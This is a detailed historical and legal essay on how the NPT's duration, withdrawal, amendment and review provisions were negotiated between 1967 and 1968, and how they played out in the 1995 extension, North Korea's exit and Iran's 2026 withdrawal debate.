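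Foster presented the second option to Roshchin on 2 December. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet delegate, soon asked what would happen if the conference could not reach a decision, and whether the six months in which a party could denounce the treaty would start with the decision or with the end of the conference. The Americans answered that they understood the six months to run from the day the conference adjourned. They thought a deadlock very unlikely, but the delegation proposed to say that if one occurred, the treaty would stay in force until the conference decided, because the text set no fixed duration.

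On 15 December Roshchin also worried that other countries might suggest shorter periods once anyone mentioned 25 years. Foster told him that the proposal provided for extending the treaty beyond 25 years, and that the two of them could resist any attempt to shorten the period.

### The Soviet deletion

In mid-January 1968 the Soviet delegation responded with its own text. It kept the conference after 25 years but dropped the two sentences of the American draft that gave each party an explicit right to denounce the treaty once the conference had met. Instead, a majority of the parties would decide whether the treaty continued indefinitely or for a further period or periods.

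According to the history released by the U.S. Department of State, Fisher objected that a country wanting to leave after 25 years would now need either a majority on its side or the emergency withdrawal clause, and that using the clause this way would weaken it. Roshchin answered that the article should not mention withdrawal twice, and that after 25 years it would not matter how anyone described it.

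This answer was thin, given how much the question mattered to governments deciding in 1968 whether to sign. The more likely Soviet reason is that the two sentences would have let West Germany leave in 1995 without giving a reason or asking anyone, which is also why the American version attracted Bonn. Without them, West Germany would have one vote among many.

The United States accepted the deletion within days. Fisher did not expect Moscow to change its mind before the committee reopened on 18 January. He considered submitting the draft without a new duration clause, but recommended including the Soviet one while reserving the right to propose changes, and Washington agreed. The Soviets were now ready to accept the American wording on safeguards, which had held up the treaty for a year, and on 17 January Fisher offered Roshchin the whole text as a package. The mission to NATO had hoped that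 a generous duration clause would make up for a disappointing safeguards article, but the package combined the American wording on safeguards with the Soviet clause on duration.

The two sentences were never restored. On 19 January a government spokesman in Bonn welcomed the article on duration but called 25 years "rather long". Brandt wrote to Rusk on 9 February that the treaty needed more flexibility on duration, amendments and reviews. Kiesinger found the letter "a little softly formulated". By then Schnippenkoetter had agreed with De Palma that regular review conferences offered the best chance of flexibility. The memorandum that Bonn circulated on 6 March asked for such conferences every five years and for a provision against nuclear blackmail. Although von Lilienfeld had called duration the key to everything five months earlier, ACDA's summary of the memorandum does not mention a request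 for a shorter term.

Italy tried again with a working paper of 20 February 1968, which would have let every party withdraw at intervals of 25 years. Italy had given up on 15 and 20 years and adopted the Soviet minimum, but it still wanted each government to decide for itself whether to remain bound. The United States doubted that the committee would favour any change. Spain was asking for 20 years, and Switzerland had called for a limited duration in a memorandum, but neither belonged to the committee. The joint draft of 11 March kept the Soviet clause, which went into the treaty unaltered.

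### What each text would have meant in 1995

The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, so the 25 years ended on 5 March 1995 for every party, whenever it had joined. West Germany and Italy ratified only in May 1975, so by March 1995 the treaty had bound them for a little less than 20 years, almost exactly as long as President Saragat had wanted.

The table applies each text to actual dates. It assumes that the conference in the American text would have met when the actual one did, from 17 April to 12 May 1995. The Italian amendment did not specify how long a renewal would last, so the first row assumes another term of the same length.

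| Text | First chance to leave | Position in 1995 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, October 1967, with X as 15 years | 5 March 1985, with notice by 5 September 1984 | Ten years into the second term, with the next exit in March 2000 | Each government |
| Italy, February 1968 | 5 March 1995 | Any party may leave, and again in 2020 | Each government |
| United States, December 1967 | After the conference of 1995 | Any party may denounce the treaty between 12 May and 12 November | Each government, after a joint discussion |
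| Final text | No scheduled exit | The conference chooses between indefinite extension and a further period or periods | A majority of all parties, for everyone |

Under the duration Italy first proposed, the first deadline for giving notice would have fallen at a bad time, in the summer of 1984. American medium-range missiles had begun to arrive in West Germany in November 1983, and the Soviet Union had walked out of the talks about them. West Germany would probably have stayed in the treaty, but governments all over the world would have had to decide whether to give notice, with no conference at which to learn one another's intentions.

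The American text would have created a different kind of pressure in 1995. Egypt, for example, was angry that Israel remained outside the treaty with a nuclear arsenal. For six months it could have threatened to leave on its own unless other countries acted. Under the final text Egypt could only vote, and its vote counted the same as any other party's.

The final text also protects the treaty in less obvious ways. It requires a majority of all the parties, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against. Immediate termination is not among the choices, so even a hostile majority could only have chosen a short extension and let the treaty expire at the end of it.

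### The extension conference

The parties met in New York under both the article on review conferences and Article X, paragraph 2, according to the decision on extension, which America's Best History reproduces in part. The treaty then had 178 members, so any option needed 90 votes for a majority.

Lawyers had argued for years about what the options were. Indefinite extension was the simplest, since the treaty would continue without further votes and a country could leave only through the withdrawal clause. A single fixed extension would probably have ended the treaty when the period ran out, because paragraph 2 provides for only one conference. Only an amendment could then have kept the treaty in force, and amending it is close to impossible.

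The plural "periods" caused most of the argument. It clearly allowed a series of terms, but the drafters had not explained what should happen when one term ended. The treaty might continue automatically unless a majority stopped it, which comes close to indefinite extension. Or it might stop unless a majority renewed it, which would have brought back the uncertainty that Rusk had warned about in 1967. Some governments also wanted to make an extension conditional on disarmament, though paragraph 2 contains no conditions and a binding one would arguably have needed an amendment.

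By 1994 Germany and Italy, which had opposed unlimited duration during the negotiations, supported it. The German foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, had called for indefinite extension in a ten-point programme on non-proliferation in December 1993. In July 1994 the European Union adopted a common policy of supporting indefinite and unconditional extension, and its members lobbied other governments to do the same.

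By 1995, Germany's and Italy's circumstances had changed. The Soviet Union no longer existed. Germany had reunited in 1990 under a treaty with the four wartime allies in which it again renounced nuclear weapons, this time with no time limit, so leaving the NPT would not have freed it to acquire them. Italy had shut its last nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987 and no longer had much of a nuclear industry to protect. Both countries had also lived under the safeguards for two decades without suffering the harm they had feared. They now gained more from keeping other states bound by the treaty than from loosening their own obligations.

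A group of non-aligned states led by Indonesia took up the old Italian complaint and proposed successive periods of 25 years, with a conference at the end of each. The treaty would then continue unless a majority decided otherwise. They argued, much as Ortona had, that if countries without nuclear weapons made their promise permanent, the nuclear powers would have less reason to keep their own promise on disarmament. The Indonesian plan was milder than anything Rome had proposed in 1967, because no country could have left on its own at the end of a period.

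Canada submitted the opposing resolution, for indefinite extension, with more than 100 co-sponsors. That was already a majority, but its supporters did not want to win by a vote, because the treaty would be weaker if dozens of members openly voted against extending it forever. The conference also could not agree on whether the ballot should be secret. South Africa, which had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, proposed a compromise in which the parties would extend the treaty indefinitely and at the same time agree on a set of disarmament principles and a stronger system of reviews.

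The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, turned this into a package, which the parties adopted without a vote on 11 May 1995. The decision on extension stated that a majority existed for indefinite extension and that the treaty would therefore continue in force indefinitely. Governments that disliked the outcome could accept this as a statement of fact without voting for it. In the other parts of the package, the parties promised to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and to meet more often to review the treaty. To satisfy Egypt and other Arab states, they also called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

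These promises were political, while the extension was legally binding. The test ban is still not in force. The Middle East has no such zone, and the 2015 review conference broke down over the plan to hold talks on one. Egypt and the other disappointed governments have protested repeatedly at conferences, but since 1995 there has been no vote on the treaty's future in which they could withhold their support.

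## The right to withdraw

The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, so a country can now leave only under Article X, paragraph 1. This allows a party, "in exercising its national sovereignty", to withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty ...". It must notify all other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance and describe these events in its notice.

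The most important words, "if it decides", let the government that wants to leave judge for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger, and no court or conference can overrule it. The events that endanger those interests must concern nuclear weapons in some way, so a dispute over fishing rights would not qualify. The three months' notice gives other governments time to persuade the country to stay or to prepare for its exit.

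The drafters copied most of the withdrawal clause from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. In those talks the Americans had wanted a right to leave if another country, above all China, carried out a nuclear test. The Soviet side answered that any sovereign state could leave a treaty anyway. The compromise mentioned sovereignty and replaced the reference to foreign tests with "extraordinary events". The NPT added the requirements to notify the Security Council and give reasons, so a government has to defend its withdrawal in public. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, signed in February 1967, is looser because it lets a party leave over circumstances that "may arise", while the NPT requires that events have already jeopardized the country's supreme interests.

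### Two exits for Bonn

On 8 March 1967, Ambassador Knappstein asked for a treaty of five or ten years and for easier withdrawal in two cases. He wanted a country facing nuclear blackmail to be able to withdraw at once, and a country that objected to an amendment to be able to leave rather than accept it. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Fisher thought the existing clause was adequate for an unacceptable amendment, and he wanted to keep the cooling-off period. Later that month the United States formally refused to widen the grounds for withdrawal or to drop the three months' notice.

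Bonn had reason to dislike the notice period. The Soviet Union, the only country Bonn seriously expected to threaten West Germany, would receive the notice both as a party to the treaty and as a permanent member of the UN Security Council, while West Germany did not belong to the UN.

But immediate withdrawal would have been of little use to a country that still needed up to two years to produce the material for a weapon. An ally could not have supplied a weapon either, because Article I also bans transfers to countries outside the treaty. To provide one, the United States would have had to withdraw as well.

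The American interpretation of the treaty already covered actual war. NATO kept American warheads in West Germany for use by allied forces, and under this interpretation no transfer would take place until there was a decision to go to war, "at which time the treaty would no longer be controlling". Bonn wanted the interpretation to refer to the outbreak of hostilities instead, since there might be no time to declare war, but the Americans declined. The German request therefore mattered mainly in a crisis short of war, when Bonn could have responded to a threat with one of its own.

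The United States wanted to handle nuclear blackmail through the United Nations. It feared that a clause in the treaty could lead to a ban proposed by the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on using nuclear weapons against parties that had none on their territory. The ban would not have protected West Germany, which had American warheads on its soil. In June 1968 the Security Council passed a resolution welcoming promises by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to seek immediate Council action if anyone threatened a non-nuclear party with nuclear weapons. The promise offered very little protection against a Soviet threat, because the Soviet Union could veto any Council action.

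The request about amendments was more successful. Fisher's first answer was not convincing, because a government would have had to describe an ordinary vote as an extraordinary event in order to withdraw. The United States then proposed that amendments should bind only the parties that ratified them. The final treaty has the same rule, so a country that loses the vote can stay in the treaty on the old terms.

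### The Italian formulas of July 1967

The Italians wanted a right to withdraw tied to the review conference, which was set in the American draft for five years after entry into force. They worried about neighbours outside the treaty. When Foster visited Rome in March 1967, they pointed out that France and Albania would not sign, and that Spain, Switzerland and Egypt might not. Foster suggested that Italy could wait to ratify until the countries that worried it most had done so, but this would have protected Italy only until it joined.

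On 5 July Rinaldo Petrignani, a counsellor at the Italian embassy in Washington, discussed three possible texts with Robert Kranich of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). Each text would have supplemented the emergency clause. All three appear in ACDA's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967).

| Formula | How a party leaves | Reason required | When it is free |
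|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It raises objections after the review conference; silence confirms membership | None | Not stated |
| 2 | It notifies the depositary governments within six months of the conference that it will not confirm | None | Three months after notice |
| 3 | It gives the same notice because it judges that the treaty's provisions or the purposes in its preamble "are not being fulfilled" | Non-fulfilment, in its own judgement | Three months after notice |

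The first formula was hardly usable because it did not make clear what happened to a party that objected. The second simply gave parties a right to leave. The third came closest to meeting the Italian complaint about disarmament. The preamble listed an end to the arms race among the treaty's aims, so Italy could have left if the nuclear powers went on building weapons. But the preamble also included the goal of eliminating all nuclear arsenals, and a government could always find that this had not happened. In practice, the third formula would therefore have restrained a determined government little more than the second.

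Kranich gave Petrignani a paper with the American objections. The United States thought an exit after the first conference would turn the treaty into a five-year commitment. The Soviet Union had insisted that only a threat to supreme interests could justify leaving. If early withdrawals wrecked the treaty, governments would need years to negotiate another, and new nuclear powers might appear in the meantime. Petrignani doubted the point about Moscow, which had recently moved from opposing safeguards to accepting them.

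Petrignani also doubted the main American argument, that parties would start preparing for a bomb before the exit date, because he expected inspectors to notice. Kranich answered that inspectors would have nothing to report, since the treaty banned the manufacture of nuclear weapons but allowed preparations for it. A party could run power reactors and stockpile plutonium. He said a ban on preparations would be impossible to negotiate or police. Petrignani then said he had never quite understood the "eight months pregnant" argument before, but now did.

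### How an exit date invites preparation

Rusk had used the same image in February to argue against a five-year treaty. To see how the argument works, suppose two hostile neighbours, A and B, each need 36 months to build a bomb from nothing. The first 30 months are legal work, such as building a reprocessing plant under safeguards, accumulating plutonium and training metallurgists. In the last six months they take the plutonium out of safeguards and make the weapon, which a party to the treaty may not do. The review conference ends in month 60, and a party that gives notice that day is free of the treaty in month 63.

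If A starts the work the treaty allows in month 33, it finishes just as its exit takes effect and has a bomb in month 69. If B starts only when it hears of A's notice in month 60, its bomb is ready in month 96, 27 months after A's. If B had also started in month 33, it would have had a bomb at the same time as A.

Whether B should prepare depends on how likely it thinks A is to leave. Suppose the preparations cost $200 million and B values avoiding the gap at $5 billion. Preparing is worthwhile if B puts the chance of A's exit above 4 per cent (200 million divided by 5 billion). Under the second Italian formula, which requires no reason for leaving, B might guess 10 per cent. Its expected loss without preparations is $500 million, so it prepares. If A can leave only by publicly declaring an emergency, B might guess 2 per cent, which lowers the expected loss to $100 million, so it does not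 prepare. A makes the same calculation about B, and each will raise its guess if it sees the other preparing.

The result depends on the two guesses, which nobody could have measured in 1967. It seems reasonable that letting countries leave on a known date without giving reasons would make withdrawal more likely. But the American argument is weaker than Kranich suggested, because all the preparations in the example are just as legal under the clause that the parties adopted. A government that is ready can declare an emergency in any month and leave three months later. In documents published by the National Security Archive, American officials warned near the end of the negotiations that countries could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty, then withdraw and quickly acquire weapons.

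### Where manufacture begins

How far a country can go toward a nuclear weapon before it withdraws depends on the word "manufacture" in Article II, which the treaty does not define. Schnippenkoetter, West Germany's disarmament commissioner, wanted to read the word as narrowly as possible. In a cable of 9 May 1968, Australia's Mission to the United Nations (1968) reported him as saying that, in the German view, the treaty would allow any nuclear work short of assembling a weapon or explosive device. He urged the Australians to state their own interpretation in public at every opportunity.

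An American official had told the Australians that Schnippenkoetter was a determined opponent of the treaty. But his colleague Rolf Ramisch, of the disarmament section in the German foreign office, gave them a defensive reason for a liberal reading. The Soviet Union had already made statements about what Germany should not be allowed to do in the nuclear field, and it was training scientists from non-nuclear countries to become IAEA inspectors. The West German government feared that the agency might give Soviet views too much weight.

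Foster told the Senate in July 1968 that a state could breach the treaty at an earlier stage. He said that facts showing that an activity was meant to produce a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would making components usable only in a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium or stockpiling plutonium would not necessarily violate the treaty if the material was under safeguards.

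Schnippenkoetter's reading would allow a country to shape the explosive charges and build the detonators and casing, as long as it did not assemble them. Safeguards would then be the main obstacle, since the country could not divert plutonium for the core without breaking Article III. Foster's reading is more sensible, because a ban on assembly alone would prohibit only the last few days of work. But Foster's reading is also harder to enforce, because it depends on proof of purpose.

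Inspectors can detect the loss of a large amount of nuclear material by checking a plant's accounts, but they cannot forbid a stockpile. In 1967 they also had little means of finding a plant that a government had not declared. Iraq was later able to run a secret enrichment programme until 1991. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

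Even in declared plants, the accounts of nuclear material never balance exactly. Fuel rods in a reactor can be counted, but a reprocessing plant handles plutonium in solution, where small measurement errors add up. Ramisch put the uncertainty at 1 to 2 per cent. He told the Australians that if a country diverted this share of the plutonium predicted for 1980, it would have enough for several hundred weapons.

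The problem was much smaller in 1967. Italy's three stations were expected to produce 270 kilograms of plutonium a year, so losses of 1 to 2 per cent would have come to 2.7 to 5.4 kilograms. The IAEA now assumes that a country needs about 8 kilograms for a first bomb, so Italy would have had to hide the losses for between one and a half and three years.

The Australians commented that Ramisch seemed to ignore that most of the plutonium would be unsuitable for weapons. His position was stronger, because in 1977 the United States disclosed that it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962.

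### If NATO ended first

In February 1968 Georg Duckwitz, state secretary in the West German foreign office, raised the problem that the United States could leave NATO while West Germany was still barred from having its own nuclear weapons. From August 1969 any NATO member could leave on a year's notice, but the NPT would run for at least 25 years.

The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* shows that Duckwitz favoured joining the treaty, and that Brandt later used similar arguments when he urged Kiesinger to sign. But Duckwitz's question concerned the basis of German policy, which was that West Germany could do without nuclear weapons because the United States protected it with its own.

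Rostow answered that a fundamental change in the American guarantee would justify withdrawal from the NPT. Bonn needed this answer because a Soviet lawyer could have argued that the end of an alliance was not an event "related to the subject matter" of the treaty. Rostow could not speak for Moscow, but the clause left the decision to West Germany.

The two notice periods also favoured Bonn. If the United States announced that it was leaving NATO, its obligations would last another 12 months, while West Germany could leave the NPT after three. But West Germany could not replace the American guarantee within those 12 months. If it needed two years to produce the material for a weapon and started on the day of the American notice, it would be without protection for at least a year. A worried government could shorten that gap only by preparing in advance, as in the example of A and B.

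Rusk advised Bonn to record its view in a Bundestag resolution instead of a reservation to the treaty. A reservation is a formal statement that excludes or changes the effect of a treaty provision for the country making it. Other parties can object to a reservation, and the Soviet Union certainly would have. A West German reservation might also have encouraged other governments to add exceptions of their own. A resolution needed no other country's consent, and although it would not have bound the other parties, Bonn could have used it to give them advance notice of the grounds on which it might leave. Bonn would have lost little by following the advice, because the withdrawal clause already let each government judge its own emergency, so a reservation was hardly needed.

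### North Korea leaves twice

No party used the clause for more than 20 years. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept full safeguards until 1992. Inspectors soon found that their samples did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had separated. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal.

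North Korea gave two reasons for withdrawing, American military exercises with South Korea and a lack of impartiality at the IAEA. The treaty's three depositaries, the United States, Britain and Russia, publicly questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter, but none claimed that the notice was therefore void. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider, with China and Pakistan abstaining. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea agreed with the United States to suspend it. The three-month notice period had served its purpose by giving the two governments a deadline for talks.

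The following year North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two light-water reactors. That deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension of its withdrawal, and that the withdrawal would take effect the next day because it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

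This reading was ingenious but probably wrong, because the notice period exists so that others can respond to the events a country gives as its reason for leaving, and the events of 2003 were new. Even if North Korea had to restart the notice period, its three months would have ended in April 2003. The Security Council met that month but took no action because China opposed it. The NPT parties have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a member. At their meetings, the chairman has held on to the country's nameplate to avoid a decision.

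North Korea then reprocessed about 8,000 spent fuel rods that had been under IAEA seal, and it tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. It had built up the material for a bomb while it was a party to the treaty, much as Kranich had described, although it had also broken its safeguards agreement. It did not need the fixed exit date that had worried the Americans in 1967. The Security Council ordered it to retract its withdrawal only after the test.

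### Attempts to make leaving harder

The treaty does not say what happens to a country's reactors and nuclear material after it withdraws. The standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the country is a party to the NPT, so a country that withdraws may be able to expel the inspectors and keep everything it imported under Article IV.

Germany, which had wanted an easier exit in 1967, was among the first to try to close this gap. In 2004 it submitted a working paper with procedures for responding to a withdrawal, and in 2005 the European Union brought a common approach to the review conference. The main ideas were that governments should consult as soon as a country gives notice, that the country remains responsible for any breach it committed while a party to the treaty, and that anything it acquired for peaceful purposes must remain in peaceful use under safeguards.

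The second point is ordinary treaty law, since a state cannot cancel an earlier breach by leaving. The third would change the law. Iran and many non-aligned countries objected that the parties could not attach new conditions to a sovereign right without amending the treaty, and no review conference has adopted the European package. In 2009 the Security Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. It also encouraged suppliers to write contracts that keep safeguards in place after a withdrawal and let them demand their goods back. Suppliers can do this without changing the treaty, but only for their own exports, not for centrifuges that a country has built itself.

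### Iran's threats

If Iran withdrew, it would be the second country to leave the treaty, and its case for leaving would be harder to dismiss than North Korea's. The American and Israeli attacks since June 2025 have included strikes on nuclear plants under safeguards, and those strikes are plainly events related to the subject matter of the treaty.

Iran has refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites or to update its reports on nuclear material. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". This may be true of some buildings, but it does not explain the missing reports. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per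 cent, and the agency cannot say where all of it is.

Iranian officials have used withdrawal mainly as a conditional threat. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran had not decided and that its decision would depend on American behaviour. He added that Iran still held to the late Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons. The next day, Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that members of parliament had submitted an exit bill. By 1 November Rezaei was more specific and suggested that Iran could leave if the fighting started again, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026).

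Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) reports that later that month the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, also called for membership to be reconsidered. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who heads parliament's national security committee, said that several bills were registered and that parliament would act urgently once the country's leaders agreed. РИА Новости's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) quotes him from an Iranian agency. Parliament had therefore prepared for an exit that the leadership had not authorised.

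Iran has good reasons to wait. Russia and China voted against the IAEA resolution, but Мельникова (2026) reports in *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему*, in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, that neither supports withdrawal. Withdrawing would also end Iran's claim to peaceful technology under Article IV. According to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), the American midterm elections have made a new full-scale attack less likely for now, so the condition Rezaei set is less likely to be met.

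Rezaei's condition resembles the one Knappstein put to Fisher in 1967, a right to leave when a nuclear power threatens the country. Iran would have to give the three months' notice that Bonn wanted to abolish. During that time it would still be bound by the treaty, and the United States and Israel would know when it would be free to build a bomb.

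## Extra votes for countries with civil reactors

On 8 March 1967, West German Ambassador Knappstein asked for easier withdrawal from the treaty. He also asked for the treaty to recognise a class of "civil nuclear powers", meaning countries with nuclear reactors on their territory, and to give them extra voting rights, which would have made withdrawal less necessary. The treaty already set five countries apart because they had nuclear weapons. West Germany could not join that group, so it proposed another to which it would belong.

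### Bonn's "civil nuclear powers"

According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the treaty would not have entered into force until a majority of the countries with civil reactors had ratified it. A review conference could then have changed or terminated it by a majority vote that included all the nuclear-weapon parties and most of the parties with reactors.

Bonn feared that countries with no nuclear industry would outvote it. Most of the treaty's future members had no nuclear power stations or reprocessing plants, so stricter rules would not hurt them. If they voted to ban reprocessing, for example, West Germany would lose its plant at Karlsruhe.

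Fisher replied that a special category would be meaningless because so many countries might have reactors. ACDA counted 50 such countries. Bonn's definition treated the power station at Gundremmingen the same as a small research reactor for training students, and even Congo and South Vietnam had such a reactor. West Germany would have had one vote among 50, and countries with only research reactors could have outvoted it.

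This was a good objection to the definition but not to the idea, because Bonn could have set a minimum size. Later in March the Americans also rejected the condition on entry into force. ACDA's summary of their reply refers to participation by all 50 reactor countries, although Knappstein had asked only for a majority. Bonn may have been raising its demand, since Ambassador Grewe told the North Atlantic Council on 4 April that entry into force should require a "consensus omnium", or everyone's agreement.

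Washington offered a rule from the Outer Space Treaty, which had opened for signature that January, instead of a special status. Under this rule, an amendment would take effect once a majority of the parties had ratified it, but would bind only those that had ratified it. The Germans found the American reply as a whole too grudging but called this offer a "tremendous step" forward.

### Who can change the treaty

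The Soviet draft, by contrast, let each nuclear-weapon party veto an amendment and made any amendment that passed binding on everyone. Roshchin did not want parties to have different obligations. His delegation also asked what would happen without the veto if a majority voted to allow peaceful nuclear explosives for all, or a nuclear force shared by NATO members.

Britain expected this resistance and suggested a compromise in April, under which an amendment would need a majority that included every member of the IAEA's Board of Governors, the agency's executive body. The board then had 25 members, and the IAEA's statute reserved some seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The British plan therefore gave some extra weight to nuclear industry, as Bonn wanted, without requiring a count of reactors.

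By 7 June the co-chairmen had two versions of the amendment provision. One gave a veto only to the nuclear-weapon parties but left other countries free not to ratify. The other gave a veto to the board members as well but bound everyone. German diplomats now objected to the first version because only the nuclear-weapon parties could block an amendment, although it contained the rule they had praised in March. Fisher complained that Bonn's position had been neither consistent nor clear. But West Germany needed both a way to stop a bad amendment and a way to escape one that passed, and each version provided only one of these.

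Moscow chose the second version for the August draft. Romania and Brazil then asked that amendments bind only the countries that ratified them, and Foster raised this with Roshchin on 2 December. He argued that no amendment was likely to pass without nearly universal support, and that a country forced to accept one might leave the treaty. On 15 December he proposed a text that combined the two protections. Moscow accepted it in January with a minor drafting change.

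| Draft | Who must approve an amendment | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| American, March 1967 | A majority of the parties | Parties that ratify it |
| Soviet, April 1967 | A majority, including all nuclear-weapon parties | All parties |
| August 1967 | A majority, including all nuclear-weapon parties and all parties on the IAEA board | All parties |
| January 1968 and final text | Same as August 1967 | Parties that ratify it |

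Under Article VIII, any party may propose an amendment, and the depositary governments must call a conference if a third of the parties ask for one. An approved amendment enters into force only when a majority of all parties have ratified it. As in the vote, that majority must include all the nuclear-weapon parties and board members.

This protects a minority. Suppose the treaty has 100 parties and 60 want to ban reprocessing. If West Germany is on the board when the proposal circulates, its vote alone can stop the ban. If it is not on the board, the ban can pass if the 60 include every country with a veto. Those 60 must then give up reprocessing, but West Germany can refuse to ratify the ban and keep its plant running. Under the August draft, the ban would have applied to West Germany too unless it left the treaty.

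The rule also protects countries that the majority has good reason to restrain. An amendment tightening inspections would not apply to a government that declined to ratify it, and that government might be the one most in need of inspection. Roshchin was right that the rule could produce unequal obligations.

It has never done so, because the parties have never amended the treaty. The IAEA board now has 35 seats, and countries in the treaty hold nearly all of them, so some 30 governments can each block a change. West Germany became one of them after the IAEA's members agreed in 1970 to enlarge the board and raise the number of seats for the most advanced countries from five to nine. The reform took effect in 1973, and West Germany has in practice held one of those seats since then. This gave it something close to the veto it had wanted as a civil nuclear power.

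### Rome's ten countries

Italy returned to the idea of a special class on 11 January 1968, a week before the first complete draft. According to the history released by the U.S. Department of State, Petrignani told De Palma that 40 ratifications were too few to bring the treaty into force. Italy wanted 80, not counting those of the nuclear-weapon signatories. The 80 would have to include the ten countries with the largest nuclear power capacity, installed or under construction. The same ten would replace the IAEA board in the vote on amendments and prepare the review conferences with the nuclear-weapon states.

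The Italian proposal corrected the flaw in the West German definition, since research reactors no longer counted and Italy was certain of a place. But because the group was small, any of its ten members could stop the treaty from entering into force, which no single reactor country could have done under the West German formula. In the North Atlantic Council, only the West German representative showed any sympathy for the plan.

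De Palma answered that a higher number would delay the treaty. Washington had figures from the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which had received 30 ratifications in nine months, 60 in 16 months and 80 in two and a half years. Washington also expected disputes over which unfinished reactors to count, and procedural problems if East Germany or Nationalist China was among the ten.

The veto worried Washington more. In February it told its mission to NATO that criteria of this kind would give a veto to West Germany, Italy, India, Japan, East Germany, Belgium, Sweden, Switzerland, Israel, the Netherlands and South Africa. The list was rough. It had 11 names for ten places and left out Canada, which had one of the largest programmes, but included Israel and South Africa, which were not building nuclear power stations.

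Still, later events show that the objection was sound. When the treaty entered into force in March 1970, East Germany and Sweden were the only countries on the American list that had ratified it. The four Euratom members followed in 1975, Japan in 1976, Switzerland in 1977 and South Africa in 1991. India and Israel have never joined. India had about 600 megawatts of nuclear capacity under construction in 1968. It would almost certainly have been among the ten, and under the Italian rule it could have kept the treaty from ever taking effect.

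The proposal reflected Italy's reasonable worry about being bound by the treaty while industrial competitors or unfriendly neighbours stayed out. But Italy could protect itself by delaying its own ratification, as Foster had suggested in March 1967, without postponing the treaty for everyone else.

Like Italy, Mexico and Spain wanted a higher threshold. Mexico had suggested 60 ratifications, and Spain wanted 60 that included at least 12 countries with power reactors or usable uranium deposits. In its memorandum of 6 March 1968, West Germany asked more vaguely that the treaty bind an "adequate number" of countries that mattered because of their development and regional importance. De Palma publicly opposed both the higher numbers and the special categories. Italy had already dropped its proposal after further talks with the Americans.

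The United States and the Soviet Union also cared which countries joined. When Foster and Roshchin discussed the number of ratifications required in November 1967, Roshchin called West German membership essential, and Foster mentioned Israel and Egypt. They agreed to keep any understanding on this subject unwritten, and within days they settled on 40. Each superpower could therefore wait for the countries it cared about without giving those countries a legal right to hold up the treaty.

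Article IX requires ratification by the three depositary governments and by 40 other signatories. The parties met that condition 20 months after the treaty opened for signature, without West Germany or Italy.

### Reviews with "teeth and claws"

In March 1967 Bonn proposed letting a review conference rewrite or end the treaty. The Americans refused, but when Schnippenkoetter came to Washington in April he still wanted a conference with "teeth and claws". He also wanted it to examine the preamble, the only part of the treaty that included the aims of ending the arms race and eliminating nuclear stockpiles. A review limited to the articles would have checked whether West Germany was keeping its promises but not whether the nuclear powers were pursuing disarmament.

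The American draft of 31 March had included the preamble in the review and allowed further reviews every five years if a majority asked for them. The August draft dropped both provisions and promised a single conference after five years. On 10 October Britain proposed restoring the preamble to the review, and Italy supported the proposal two days later. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Meeting* (1967), Caracciolo complained that the disarmament aims had no "logical sequel" in the articles. He thought the British wording would make the review an effective instrument for carrying out the whole treaty.

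That month Japan proposed reviews every five years, and the Americans promoted the idea as a substitute for a limited term. A dissatisfied government might be less inclined to leave if it knew when it could next complain in public. Foster told Roshchin that regular reviews could help remove incentives for withdrawal. Reviews were a poor replacement for Bonn and Rome because a conference could not release anyone from the treaty. This suited Washington, which had been resisting an exit date since February.

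Moscow resisted even this. On 18 November Roshchin said that periodic reviews contradicted the idea of unlimited duration. He also opposed reviewing the preamble because its commitment to general and complete disarmament was unlikely to be fulfilled soon, which was the same reason other countries wanted it reviewed.

In January Roshchin offered to consider further conferences if the nuclear powers could veto them. De Palma said this would look like giving with one hand and taking away with the other. The Soviet delegation then suggested requiring a two-thirds majority to call one. On 8 February Sweden proposed a simple majority, which the United States supported. Moscow accepted the Swedish and British amendments on 10 March, one day before the co-chairmen submitted their joint draft.

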